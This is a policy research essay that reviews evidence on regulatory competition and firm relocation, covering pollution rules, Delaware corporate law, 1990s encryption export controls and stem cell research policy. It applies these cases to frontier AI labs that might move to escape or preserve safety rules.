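Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed the wider literature in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017) and found that strict environmental rules have some small adverse effects on trade, jobs and the location of plants, mostly in a few basic industries that use a lot of energy. Transport costs, distance from customers, the quality of local workers and money already invested in plants all matter more. In one of their own studies, covering 42 countries, a 10 per cent increase in the gap between two countries' energy prices raised imports by only 0.2 per cent.

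Effects are larger over short distances. List and colleagues (2003) found that New York State counties under much stricter federal air-pollution rules in the 1980s attracted nearly 63 per cent fewer relocating plants than the state's other counties. Levinson (1996), by contrast, found that differences in rules between states did not systematically affect where manufacturers put new plants. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that a difference in rules matters more between neighbouring counties because they have more in common.

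The evidence on moves abroad is inconclusive. Hanna (2010) found that American multinationals in strictly regulated counties increased their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent, but Manderson and Kneller (2012) found no sign that British firms with high environmental costs were more likely to set up foreign subsidiaries. If labs behave like manufacturers, strict rules are more likely to drive one from California to Texas than from the United States to France.

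Existing plants also tend to stay where they are. Kahn (1997) found that plants in strictly regulated American counties were less likely to close than plants elsewhere but grew more slowly. One possible explanation is that harsher rules for newcomers protected established plants from competition. This suggests watching where labs build their next data centres, because a lab could shift much of its computing abroad over several years without announcing that it was leaving.

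### Why footloose industries respond more

Industries differ greatly in how easily they can move. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Ederington, Levinson and Minier used data on 382 American industries from 1978 to 1992 to study three obstacles to moving: the cost of transporting the product, the cost of buildings and other fixed structures, and the benefit of being near other firms in the same industry.

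Ederington and colleagues found that, on average, pollution costs had no detectable effect on trade. But among industries in the most mobile fifth on all three measures, a 10 per cent rise in pollution costs went with a rise of about 3.2 per cent in net imports. Among the least mobile fifth, the rise was 0.4 per cent. Fixed plant was the most important obstacle to moving, and the only one that remained statistically significant when all three were tested together.

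Industries that pollute heavily also tend to be hard to move. Cement works and pulp mills, for example, have some of the highest plant costs in manufacturing. This helps explain why earlier studies found so little effect, since the firms with the most reason to leave were often the least able to. Ederington and colleagues found no support for economists' usual explanation, that pollution control costs too little to influence where firms locate. Industries with high pollution costs were no more sensitive to a given cost increase than other industries.

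Data centres are the part of a frontier lab most like a cement works. A lab that rents its compute has less money sunk in buildings than one that owns it, so it should be more likely to move in response to rules, provided it can rent enough compute elsewhere.

The effect of regulation also depends on the destination. Ederington and colleagues found that higher pollution-control costs in the United States increased net imports from poorer countries but had no significant effect on trade with rich ones. Rich countries had similar standards, and a firm may not think it worth moving to a country that will soon adopt the rules it is trying to escape. By the same reasoning, a lax lab would have less reason to move to a rich democracy that is likely to pass its own AI safety law.

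### When governments compete and when they don't

Dechezleprêtre and Sato offer two possible explanations for the small effects they found. Firms may exaggerate the risk of relocation when they lobby, in which case a government can usually ignore the threat. Governments may also avoid imposing strict rules on firms that might leave, which would make such rules appear harmless. In that case, the threat of relocation influences policy even if no firm moves.

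Some evidence suggests that governments have given way. Ederington and Minier (2003) found signs that the United States set environmental policy strategically, with trade influencing how strict it was. When they allowed for this, they found that regulation had a larger effect on trade. But it doesn't follow that governments generally undercut one another. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that politics within each jurisdiction usually produces a variety of rules, and that firms and people choose the places that suit them. Economists call this Tiebout sorting, after Charles Tiebout, who proposed in 1956 that people choose among towns according to their services. Where rules did converge, it was more often because governments had agreed on common standards or copied one another.

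American antitrust law in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries is an example of such variety. By the early 1900s, a few north-eastern states, where big business was powerful, had stopped enforcing their antitrust laws. Some other states stepped up enforcement, especially the plains states, where farmers had more political influence. Lamoreaux argues that historians generalised too much from the north-east. It is hard to see why the plains states would have stepped up enforcement if a race to the bottom had been the main force.

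Fox (2000), in *Antitrust and Regulatory Federalism*, found a modest race to the bottom in modern competition law alongside a race to the top, as well as competition to provide the model for the rest of the world. Magnuson, in *The Race to the Middle*, argues that American states often settle in the middle, on satisfactory but unremarkable rules, because companies like rules they already know, compatible rules are more useful, and a state with mainstream rules is less likely to provoke the federal government into taking over.

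### The contest over company charters

The best-known competition between American states is for company charters, and it is also the one in which moving is cheapest. An American company can choose any state's company law by incorporating there, wherever it operates. Most large public companies choose Delaware. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano 2014) reports that the state got an average of 17 per cent of its tax revenue from incorporations between 1966 and 2000.

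In 1974 the law professor William Cary called this a race for the bottom. He argued that because managers choose where to incorporate, Delaware had written its law to please them at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company with bad legal protections, so a rival could buy it cheaply and its managers would lose their jobs. To avoid this, managers would choose a state whose law was good for shareholders, and states would compete by improving their law.

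Romano, who has defended state competition since the 1980s, thinks the evidence favours Winter. Eight studies measured how companies' share prices moved, relative to what investors would otherwise have expected, around the announcement of a change in their state of incorporation. All eight found gains, averaging 1.28 per cent, though not all were statistically significant.

Comparisons between companies are less clear. Daines (2001) found that the stock market valued Delaware companies about 5 per cent more highly, relative to their assets, than similar companies elsewhere. Subramanian (2004), using data from later years, found a gap of 2.8 per cent that was no longer significant by the end of the period. Delaware may also attract better companies, in which case its law would not explain the gap. The evidence fits poorly with a simple race to the bottom, but it gives only moderate support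 to a race to the top.

Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2002 that there was hardly any race among states, because most charged low fees, made little effort to attract companies and had little to gain from doing so. A speaker on the Cato Institute podcast episode *Delaware vs Elon Musk Corporate Law Showdown* also says there wasn't really a race until recently, because Delaware had already won.

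Romano replies that other states compete defensively, by trying to keep the companies they have. In 1985 Delaware's supreme court held that a company's outside directors had breached their duty by approving a merger without informing themselves properly. Liability insurance for directors was already becoming expensive and hard to get. By 1987, 35 states had changed their laws to reduce directors' exposure to lawsuits. Most settled on Delaware's approach, which let a company amend its charter to limit what directors would owe for careless decisions. In several states, the stated purpose, according to the legislative record or commentary by lawyers, was to stop local companies from reincorporating in Delaware.

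This is good evidence that governments change their rules when firms can leave cheaply. It is less clear that the change was for the worse, since shareholders may benefit if capable people are willing to serve as directors. Some states had also tried more aggressive changes than Delaware's, and the most harmful option was not the one that spread.

Nevada went further, rewriting its law in the 2000s to give managers much more protection from lawsuits, and it attracts companies that want that protection. Michal Barzuza and David Smith (2013) found that Nevada companies had to correct their published accounts more often than companies incorporated elsewhere. Larry Ribstein offered a more charitable explanation, that small companies incorporate there to avoid the cost of frivolous lawsuits. Either way, Nevada shows that one permissive jurisdiction can attract the companies that most want permissive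 rules, even if most companies go somewhere stricter. One such country could be enough for an AI lab that wants lax safety rules.

State laws against hostile takeovers suggest that large local employers can sway legislation. More than forty states passed laws that made it harder to buy a company against its managers' wishes, often at the request of a local company that was facing a bid. Romano explains that a large company could sway legislators who worried about losing local jobs if the bidder won. Delaware passed a milder law later, partly because no single company had that much influence there. A state with one or two frontier labs may be more like the other states than like Delaware, and its labs may get weaker rules through ordinary lobbying, without threatening to leave.

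Investor pressure limited how far states went with anti-takeover laws. When Pennsylvania passed an especially severe one, the share prices of Pennsylvania companies fell. Large investors pressed managers to opt out of the law, most public companies in the state did so, and hardly any other state copied it.

Delaware also offers a partial answer to the problem of host countries that break their promises. Romano argues that the state's dependence on incorporation fees reassures companies that it will keep its law responsive to their needs. A small country that relied heavily on a lab's taxes would likewise have a strong reason to keep its promises after the lab had moved there. But it would be just as responsive to a lab that wanted weaker safety rules.

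### What location subsidies achieve

Governments also compete by paying firms to come or stay. American states and cities spend about $46 billion a year on business tax incentives, roughly three times as much as in the 1990s. Firms rarely reveal where they would have gone without the money, so it is hard to tell how much of this spending affects where they locate.

In *'But For' Percentages*, Bartik (2018) collected 34 estimates from 30 studies of how often incentives determine where a firm locates, expands or stays. Bartik concludes that typical incentives probably change between 2 and 25 per cent of the decisions they are meant to influence, and adds that many of the studies are biased towards finding that incentives work.

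Suppose a state gives $10 million to each of 100 firms, and each firm employs 200 people. The state spends $1 billion on 20,000 jobs, or $50,000 per job. If the money changed 25 per cent of the firms' decisions, the state gained 25 firms at a cost of $40 million each, or $200,000 per job. If it changed 2 per cent, the state gained two firms at $500 million each, or $2.5 million per job. The cost of attracting a firm is therefore between 4 and 50 times the award.

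A subsidy that attracts a firm may still bring less than its supporters hope. Slattery and Zidar (2020) found some direct employment gains when a state attracted a firm, but no strong evidence that tax incentives for individual firms increased wider economic growth. The evidence on benefits to other local firms was mixed. They also found that subsidies had become less closely tied to how much the recipients invested.

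The same arithmetic applies to weaker safety rules. If a state relaxes a rule for ten labs because one of them might leave, it loses the rule's safety benefit at all ten, including those that would have stayed. If none would have left, it gets nothing in return. Unlike the cost of a subsidy, which appears in a budget, the lost safety may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

### How far the findings apply to frontier labs

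How far the pollution results apply to AI labs depends partly on how much the rule costs. Running pollution controls cost the American manufacturers in Levinson and Taylor's data an average of 1.2 per cent of the value they added. A law that mainly requires a lab to publish a safety framework and report incidents probably costs a large lab a smaller share than that, so the usual finding of a small effect should apply. A binding limit on how fast a lab may develop its models could make it lose its place in the market, which would be a much stronger reason to leave than most firms in these studies had.

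Averages are also less useful when there are only a few firms. A state with three frontier labs would lose a third of them if one left, so its government may give way even to a threat it thinks the lab is unlikely to carry out. Bartik's figures are a reason to doubt a lab's claim that a government's offer or rule will decide where it goes, but they can't be used to work out how likely that is for a particular lab.

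The charter studies are limited in a different way, because they measure success by what happens to shareholders. Romano defends competition on the assumption that company law does not significantly affect anyone else. That may be reasonable for rules about mergers and directors' liability, but a catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly hurt people who own no shares in the lab. Investors might welcome a move that freed a lab from an expensive safety commitment, and the share price would then rise, as it did for companies moving to Delaware. In that case, Winter's mechanism would lower safety standards.

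Like the models of tax competition, this research applies better to a lab that wants looser rules than to one that wants to keep strict standards. None of it measures how often firms leave because their government wants them to lower their standards. A lab leaving for that reason would face much the same practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of moving a data centre. But if it cared enough about a red line, it might accept a moving cost that no manufacturer would pay to save 1 per cent on pollution control.

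## Encryption companies under United States export controls

Most of the manufacturers in those studies wanted looser rules. American encryption companies in the 1990s, by contrast, wanted to sell foreign customers software that protected their data better than the government wanted. Several of the companies arranged to develop that software outside the country.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has too many for anyone to search them all.

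### The rules of the 1990s

American law classed strong encryption as a munition. To export it, a company needed specific approval from the State Department, which could take as long as it liked and refuse on very general grounds, without court review. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) contrasts this process with the Commerce Department's process for goods with both civil and military uses. Commerce had 120 days to decide, could refuse only on specific grounds, and had to consider whether foreigners could get an equivalent product elsewhere.

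The committee thought the controls had two purposes. They slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad, which helped American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages. They also let the government see and influence what companies were building.

From 1992, a mass-market program could move to the Commerce list if it used 40-bit keys and the public keys that set up a connection had no more than 512 bits. (Public keys have to be longer because an attacker can break the usual kind by factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every key.) Banks could export stronger products, and American firms could usually get a licence to use them in their own foreign offices.

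The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and suspected it was a political compromise. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in the same time on a single $83,000 machine.

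In December 1996 the government moved all non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list, but controlled it more strictly than other goods on that list. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (Bureau of Export Administration, 1996) allowed a company to export 56-bit products for two years if it submitted a plan to develop or market "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's knowledge. The company had to renew its permission every six months by meeting the milestones in its plan.

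The same rule restricted the technical help Americans could give to people developing controlled encryption abroad, so a company couldn't simply send its engineers overseas to do the work. The rule did not control printed source code, the human-readable text of a program, but exporting the same text on a disk still required a licence.

The controls loosened in stages after that. By the end of 1998, American companies could send encryption of any strength to their overseas subsidiaries, and banks, insurers, health organisations and online merchants in many countries could buy it too. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) made a larger change in January of that year. After a technical review, companies could sell products of any key length to any non-government customer, except in a few embargoed places such as Iran and North Korea. Programmers could put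 open-source encryption code online without a review if they told the bureau where to find it. The government kept its power to review many sales to foreign governments.

### Writing the software somewhere else

The National Research Council listed several apparently legal ways around the controls. An American company could sell the source code of a product without encryption to a foreign firm, which could then add it. A foreign company could buy an American one, and the government generally did not try to recover the products. An American company could also work with an independent firm abroad that used publicly known cryptography.

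C2Net, a small Californian company, chose to develop its software abroad. Its main product was Stronghold, a web server that combined the free Apache software with SSLeay, a free encryption library by the Australian programmer Eric Young. Parekh (1996), the company's president, told a mailing list that all its development took place outside the United States. He later told Dennis, in *Interview with Sameer Parekh*, that the company had nine people in America, two abroad and a few contractors. The American staff handled sales, marketing and documentation. They did only a little testing, because Parekh thought testing came too close to breaking the export rules.

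C2Net therefore remained an American company and moved only the activity that the law restricted. Parekh wouldn't say which country the programmers were in, fearing that the US government would put pressure on it. The Clinton administration had appointed an envoy, David Aaron, to persuade other countries to adopt similar controls. Forbes' *Politics for the really cool* (1997) reported that the company sold its products through a subsidiary in Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean.

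Parekh had also heard rumours that officials from the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence service, had visited other firms and warned that their encryption work could damage the rest of their business. He believed C2Net was safe from this pressure because it had no other business. Rumours are weak evidence, but a company with many products and government customers has more to lose than a specialist, and in this respect a frontier lab looks more like Microsoft than C2Net.

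RSA Data Security, a much larger encryption company, went abroad with the government's permission. In January 1999 it announced a subsidiary in Brisbane that would develop and sell full-strength encryption worldwide. It had spent months negotiating with the Commerce Department, according to American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley* (1999). The condition was that RSA could not use American technology or employees to make the product. *RSA's Australian deal* (Bellovin, 1999), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, confirms that the department approved the plan.

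RSA met the condition by hiring Eric Young and his collaborator Tim Hudson and basing the product on SSLeay. Two American companies therefore avoided the controls using the same free Australian library. Queensland welcomed the business, and its premier opened the Brisbane centre, as John Davidson reported in the Australian press.

Neither company could be sure that its host would stay permissive. Bellovin pointed out that Australia might start regulating encryption exports because of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among several dozen countries on exports of arms and sensitive technology. The arrangement's members had revised its encryption rules the month before. In the bargaining model, a home state that persuades hosts to copy its rules makes leaving less attractive without having to block anyone's departure. Aaron's mission was an attempt to do this, but it had limited success.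 GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey of national laws by a coalition of civil liberties groups, found that the international trend was towards relaxation.

The makers of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email and files, used the exemption for print. Its author, Phil Zimmermann, had spent three years under criminal investigation after earlier versions spread across the internet. In 1997 the company he had founded published the source code of version 5 in 12 volumes totaling about 6,000 pages. Volunteers led by the Norwegian activist Ståle Schumacher took the books to Norway and scanned the code back into a computer. Schumacher said the company had no part in this, according to *Publish and be scanned*, an Irish Times report from the time.

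Gene Hoffman, an insider, later gave a different account in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020). He recalls that the company chose a typeface that scanners could read easily and that he secretly packed a box of the books. He gave the box to an acquaintance at a meeting of privacy activists, and the acquaintance sent it abroad by courier. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry but dropped it about two weeks later, after concluding that selling a book was legal. Hoffman credits the episode with getting encryption off the munitions list, but the government had made that change the previous December. An unauthorised copy of the program had also already reached a server in the Netherlands before the scanning was finished.

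### Counting foreign suppliers

Critics of the controls argued that foreigners could already buy strong encryption elsewhere. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began counting foreign products in 1993 and had found 656 by December 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) raised the total to 805, from 35 countries. Lance Hoffman, a computer scientist at George Washington University, and his colleagues appealed for information on specialist mailing lists, went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. At least 167 of the products used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard.

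A count of products doesn't measure how many people use them or how well they work. The National Research Council had looked at brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products in the earlier survey and found that many of the products had serious flaws. One British product allowed keys of a single character. The council added that American products weren't necessarily better, and Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, partly funded their research. That is a reason to be cautious about how they framed the results, though anyone could check the list of products.

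The committee's main reservation was that most customers wanted the convenience of encryption built into a browser or an office program, and very few foreign companies sold such products. The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, although a determined foreign government could already protect its messages. Both sides of the argument were partly right because they were talking about different users.

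Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, when American and British officials were again asking for back doors. They collected about 600 products by appealing to readers of Bruce Schneier's security blog and newsletter, then searched Wikipedia, app stores and code repositories for more. Of the 865 products they found, 546 came from outside the United States, including 112 from Germany, the largest foreign source. The drop from the earlier survey's 805 foreign products is weak evidence of a trend, because both teams regarded their totals as minimums and the market had changed almost completely.

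Schneier and colleagues also described some products as "jurisdictionally agile". After the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, other people continued it in versions based in France, Germany and Tanzania. Silent Circle, a secure communications company, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland the same year. A free project with volunteers in several countries can move even more easily.

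"A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products" concluded that a compulsory back door would mostly affect innocent people, because serious criminals would switch to a foreign product. That seems right about serious criminals, but it means that foreign products do little to protect everyone else, because most people use whatever comes with their computer or phone. A government that can control the most popular products still controls most people's security, even when hundreds of alternatives exist.

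### How much the controls cost American firms

Software companies complained loudly that the controls cost them sales. When the National Research Council tried to check this, it could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The lowest plausible figure was a few hundred million dollars a year, counting only products sold specifically for security. The highest was many tens of billions, counting all the hardware and software that might include encryption.

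Lost sales are hard to define and to count. A customer who rejects an American bid may have done so because of the price, and a customer who never asks for a bid leaves no record. If a company loses the sale of an office program because its encryption is too weak, it isn't clear whether to count the value of the whole program or only that of the encryption. The committee thought the lowest figure for lost sales was too small to settle the policy debate but would probably grow quickly.

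The German company Brokat best illustrates what worried American firms. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1998 report in which a committee advising the Commerce Department described how Brokat broke into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half the European market. Encryption brought in at most 10 per cent of its revenue, so the controls had helped Brokat win a much larger business than encryption alone. As in the pollution studies, business could go abroad without any American firm moving.

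### Why the government gave way

The existence of foreign encryption products did not by itself persuade the government to relax its controls. Researchers had presented counts of these products to Congress from 1993, but President Clinton stated in a 1996 order that exports could do harm even where comparable products were available abroad. The Commerce Department's new rule therefore excluded foreign availability as a ground for approval. Three years later the administration abandoned most of the controls, so either something else had changed or the same argument had become more persuasive.

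Court challenges are one possible reason the United States relaxed its controls. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and sued in 1995 over the requirement to get a licence first. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects source code because cryptographers use it to express scientific ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing rules gave officials too much power to stop publication. In September the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, so the ruling no longer stood as precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, lost a similar case in 1998 but won on appeal in April 2000, when a second court held that the First Amendment covers source code.

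The timing suggests that Bernstein's case mattered. The White House announced its new policy in September 1999, four months after he won. The new rules also removed most of the restrictions on open-source code, which were the rules most exposed to a free speech challenge. But the majority in Bernstein's case said that it wasn't protecting all software. A victory for Bernstein would have let academics publish their code, but not necessarily let Netscape sell a full-strength browser in Germany, and the government allowed both. Junger's victory came too late to have caused the change.

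Industry had been pressing for broader freedom to export encryption, with growing support in Congress. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the PROTECT Act, a 1999 bill, a supporter explained that it would let companies export strong encryption as soon as foreign products matched it. The bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee but went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. It could still have influenced the administration, which might have preferred to write its own rules.

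The growth of internet commerce gave the lobbyists a better argument than they had in 1996. Online shops and banks needed encryption that customers in other countries could use. Foreign suppliers mattered more once this market existed, because a foreign company that won customers with its encryption could then sell them other products, as Brokat had.

The January 2000 rule contains some direct evidence that foreign competition influenced policy. American companies worried that the European Union would let its firms export encryption freely to one another and to certain other countries. The Bureau of Export Administration promised that if this happened, the administration would make sure American exporters were not at a disadvantage. The government was offering in advance to match a rival's looser rules, much as American states copied Delaware's limits on directors' liability.

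There is less sign that departures by American firms forced the change. C2Net was tiny. RSA opened its subsidiary with the Commerce Department's approval, after the government had announced an earlier round of relaxation in September 1998. A government that regarded such moves as a serious threat would probably have tried to stop them. Foreign competition, commerce and the courts all look like more important causes than the departures, though this reading is tentative because the officials' private reasoning is missing. The offshore projects probably helped mainly by making it obvious that an American company could supply strong encryption to foreigners despite the controls.

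### The lasting cost of weakened products

The controls also weakened security inside the United States, although they did not limit what companies could sell there. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and supporting two versions of a product was expensive, so many sold a single version that would pass export review. Netscape offered a version of its browser with strong encryption in American shops, but most people downloaded the weaker one because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped one of its operating systems worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default.

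Many websites still accepted weak "export" encryption fifteen years after the controls ended. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on which type of encryption to use. In the 1990s engineers included export options with 512-bit public keys. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited these options.

In FREAK, an attacker who could intercept the connection altered the browser's opening message to request an export key. The website replied with a 512-bit key, and a bug in several major browsers made them accept it even though they had requested a stronger one. The attacker could then factor the key for about $100 of rented computing time and read the traffic. The National Security Agency's website was among those affected.

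Logjam was a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys, which relies on a large prime number that many websites can share. After a week of computing for a particular 512-bit prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute. Because 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, one week's work exposed about 7 per cent of the million most popular websites.

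Companies share the blame with the government, since they could have removed the export options in 2000. But a government that demands a weaker product is likely to overlook the risk that the product will outlast the demand. If a government made an AI lab build a version of its model with fewer safeguards, that version might still exist after later officials withdrew the demand.

### Later threats over surveillance law

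In more recent disputes, governments have wanted access to messages or stored files, and companies have mostly threatened to withdraw from a market rather than move to another country. In February 2023 Meredith Whittaker, president of the American messaging service Signal, said Signal would leave Britain if the Online Safety Bill forced it to weaken its encryption. The bill let the communications regulator, Ofcom, order services to scan messages for child abuse material. WhatsApp also said it would refuse to weaken its encryption.

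In September 2023 a British minister told Parliament that Ofcom would issue such an order only if scanning was technically feasible. The bill became law the next month with the power still in it, and Signal stayed. The companies had won an assurance, but a later government could withdraw it. Security researchers had also campaigned against the clause, so it's hard to say how much the companies' threat to leave contributed.

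In early 2025 the press reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most iCloud data, including backups, so that even Apple can't read it. In February Apple responded by withdrawing the setting from new users in Britain. In August America's director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. By October the press had reported a new order limited to British users' data, and Apple had still not restored the setting.

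Apple kept its commitment in the narrow sense that it did not build a back door. But British customers lost the encryption setting, and police with the right legal authority can now get backups from Apple that the setting would have made inaccessible. Withdrawing it from Britain protected Apple's users elsewhere much better than those in Britain. Support from the American government probably also helped Apple, and a lab in a dispute with that government could not count on such support.

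Proton, a Swiss company that runs an encrypted email service, has moved some of its equipment. In 2025 the Swiss government proposed surveillance rules that would make many online services identify their users and keep records about them. Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen, said the company would leave if the rules took effect. In July, before Switzerland had adopted them, Proton announced that it was moving most of its physical infrastructure out of the country, starting with the servers for its new AI assistant. It named Germany and Norway as destinations.

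The proposal met heavy opposition in Switzerland, and Proton kept its headquarters in Geneva, where it remained subject to Swiss law. Silent Circle had chosen Switzerland as a refuge only eleven years earlier. A lab that moves to preserve a red line takes the same risk that its new host country will later try to change the rules.

### Whether the analogy holds for AI labs

In all these cases the company had a stricter standard than the government for protecting users' data. But American officials in the 1990s saw strong encryption as a dangerous capability that could help terrorists and hostile states, and the export controls as a safety rule. On that view C2Net was a lax company escaping a strict government. The same history can therefore support the conclusion that mobility strengthens safety commitments or that it erodes them, depending on whether strong encryption did more to protect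 people or to endanger them. Most security experts now think it did more to protect them, but that judgement doesn't carry over to AI models.

The practical differences between encryption companies and frontier labs are larger. The National Research Council pointed out that anyone could copy encryption software perfectly at almost no cost, and that people could take the underlying knowledge abroad with them. Two Australians had written an encryption library good enough for RSA to sell, without using American technology. A frontier lab's model weights are also easy to copy, but running them for millions of customers takes a large amount of compute, which a lab can't easily ship abroad. A lab would also find it very difficult to meet the condition RSA accepted, that the product be built abroad without American staff or technology, because a new model built that way would hardly be the same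 lab's product.

Free speech law would help a lab less than it helped Bernstein. He wanted to publish his work, whereas most frontier labs keep their weights secret and would want to move them abroad without publishing them. Judges also considered it important that programmers read source code and learn from it. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, so a court might well treat them as a machine rather than as speech. The American government has already used export law to restrict access to AI models, and it did not have to argue that published text was a weapon.

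Customers also wanted strong encryption, so a company that kept its encryption strong could expect to gain sales by going abroad. Some customers may prefer an AI model from a lab with strict safety rules. But a lab's refusal to build autonomous weapons isn't a feature that most buyers pay for, and a host government with its own army might want the lab to drop it.

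## Biotechnology companies and scientists who moved

A handful of programmers with ordinary computers could write encryption software in another country. Biologists also need laboratories, living material and sometimes patients, which makes them somewhat more like AI developers. Governments have restricted parts of biological research since the 1970s, and the scientists and companies that left mostly wanted looser limits than the government did, so their history is mainly evidence about AI labs that want the same. It also matters whether they were leaving a country that banned their research, one that refused to fund it, or one that allowed it but where much of the public was hostile to it.

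### American stem cell scientists after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of cell in the body. A team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998, using a method that destroyed embryos. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on existing cell lines, which are stocks of cells that keep renewing themselves in the laboratory. Levine (2007) put the number of approved lines at 21. Scientists could still make and study new lines with private or state money if they kept that work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. The policy lasted until March 2009.

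Many people expected scientists to leave. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell researcher, left the University of California, San Francisco for Britain in 2001 and blamed political uncertainty, although he had decided to go before Bush's announcement.

Aaron Levine, then at Princeton University, surveyed stem cell scientists and a comparison group of biomedical researchers in less contentious fields for *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the main figures. Among scientists who ran their own research groups, those working on stem cells were 1.6 times more likely to have had a job offer in the previous year and 5.3 times more likely to have had one from abroad. An estimated 12 per cent had offers both from abroad and from within the United States. Nearly 34 per cent of stem cell scientists' offers came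 from California, compared with 11 per cent of the comparison group's.

Universities compete for people in any fashionable field, so some of the difference probably had nothing to do with federal policy. Offers also don't always lead to moves, but the addresses on scientists' published papers show where they went. Among human embryonic stem cell researchers who changed city, the share going abroad rose in 2003 and soon fell back, though the numbers are too small to rule out chance. The share moving to California rose from about 5 per cent in 2003 to 12 per cent in 2006, then fell to about 7 per cent, which was normal for life scientists.

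California was attractive because in November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. Lawsuits delayed the bonds, but scientists seem to have moved in anticipation of the money. *Policy considerations for states supporting stem cell research* (Levine, 2008) reports that four more states were by then funding stem cell research. These states wanted to get around the federal limits and hoped to attract scientists and companies.

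Singapore opened a large biomedical research park, Biopolis, in 2003 and recruited well-known foreign scientists. Two of them, the American cancer geneticists Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, arrived in 2006 but left for Houston in 2011, after Singapore tied more of its research money to industrial uses. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive policy predicted which countries stem cell scientists preferred. But China appealed to American scientists in many biomedical fields, and mostly to members of the Chinese diaspora, so its stem cell rules can explain only part of its appeal.

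Britain allowed research on human embryos, but a national regulator had to license every project. Privately funded work in much of the United States needed no such licence. British scientists had clear permission and public money, and some Americans evidently preferred that to fewer restrictions without federal funding. An AI lab might likewise accept stricter rules in another country if they were more predictable.

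### What happened to the research

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured research output rather than scientists' movements. They counted how many papers cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells each year, separating American authors from foreign ones. For comparison, they did the same with 51 papers on RNA interference, a technique for switching off genes. Both fields began growing rapidly in 1998 after discoveries in America, but Bush's policy did not apply to RNA interference, and scientists could not easily switch between the two.

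Suppose American and foreign authors each wrote 100 papers a year on RNA interference and 100 on stem cells before 2001. Later, each group writes 200 a year on RNA interference, and the foreigners also write 200 on stem cells, but the Americans write only 120. The American shortfall in stem cell papers is 40 per cent. Furman and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this comparison and estimated a shortfall of 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 they could no longer detect one.

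The recovery began before much state money arrived. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors within two years, and kept its privately funded laboratories separate from its federal ones. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001, so working with someone in a permissive country was apparently a good substitute for moving there.

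There are two reasons for caution about these estimates. First, the shortfall was already 51 per cent in 2001, and since papers take six months or more to appear, an announcement in August could hardly have caused it. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty after the 2000 election. Second, the result depends on the comparison group. Measured against research on adult and animal stem cells, the shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. Scientists could switch to those cells quite easily, and more of them may have done so than moved abroad. Switching would have reduced American output in one field and raised it in the other.

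Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect. They counted 1,847 publications on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. Scientists based in America accounted for 34 per cent of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because very few papers on these cells appeared before 2004 and a severe early shortfall therefore barely affects the total for the whole period.

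The same study has better evidence on bans. Ten countries, including Germany and Italy, had laws or strong norms against the research. Together they produced 25 per cent of the papers on RNA interference but only 11 per cent of those on human embryonic stem cells. Germany's share of the stem cell papers was 4 per cent, half its share of papers on other stem cells. Some of these countries allowed work on imported cell lines, so these numbers probably understate the effect of a complete ban. The figures don't show that German scientists emigrated, since many could have worked on something else.

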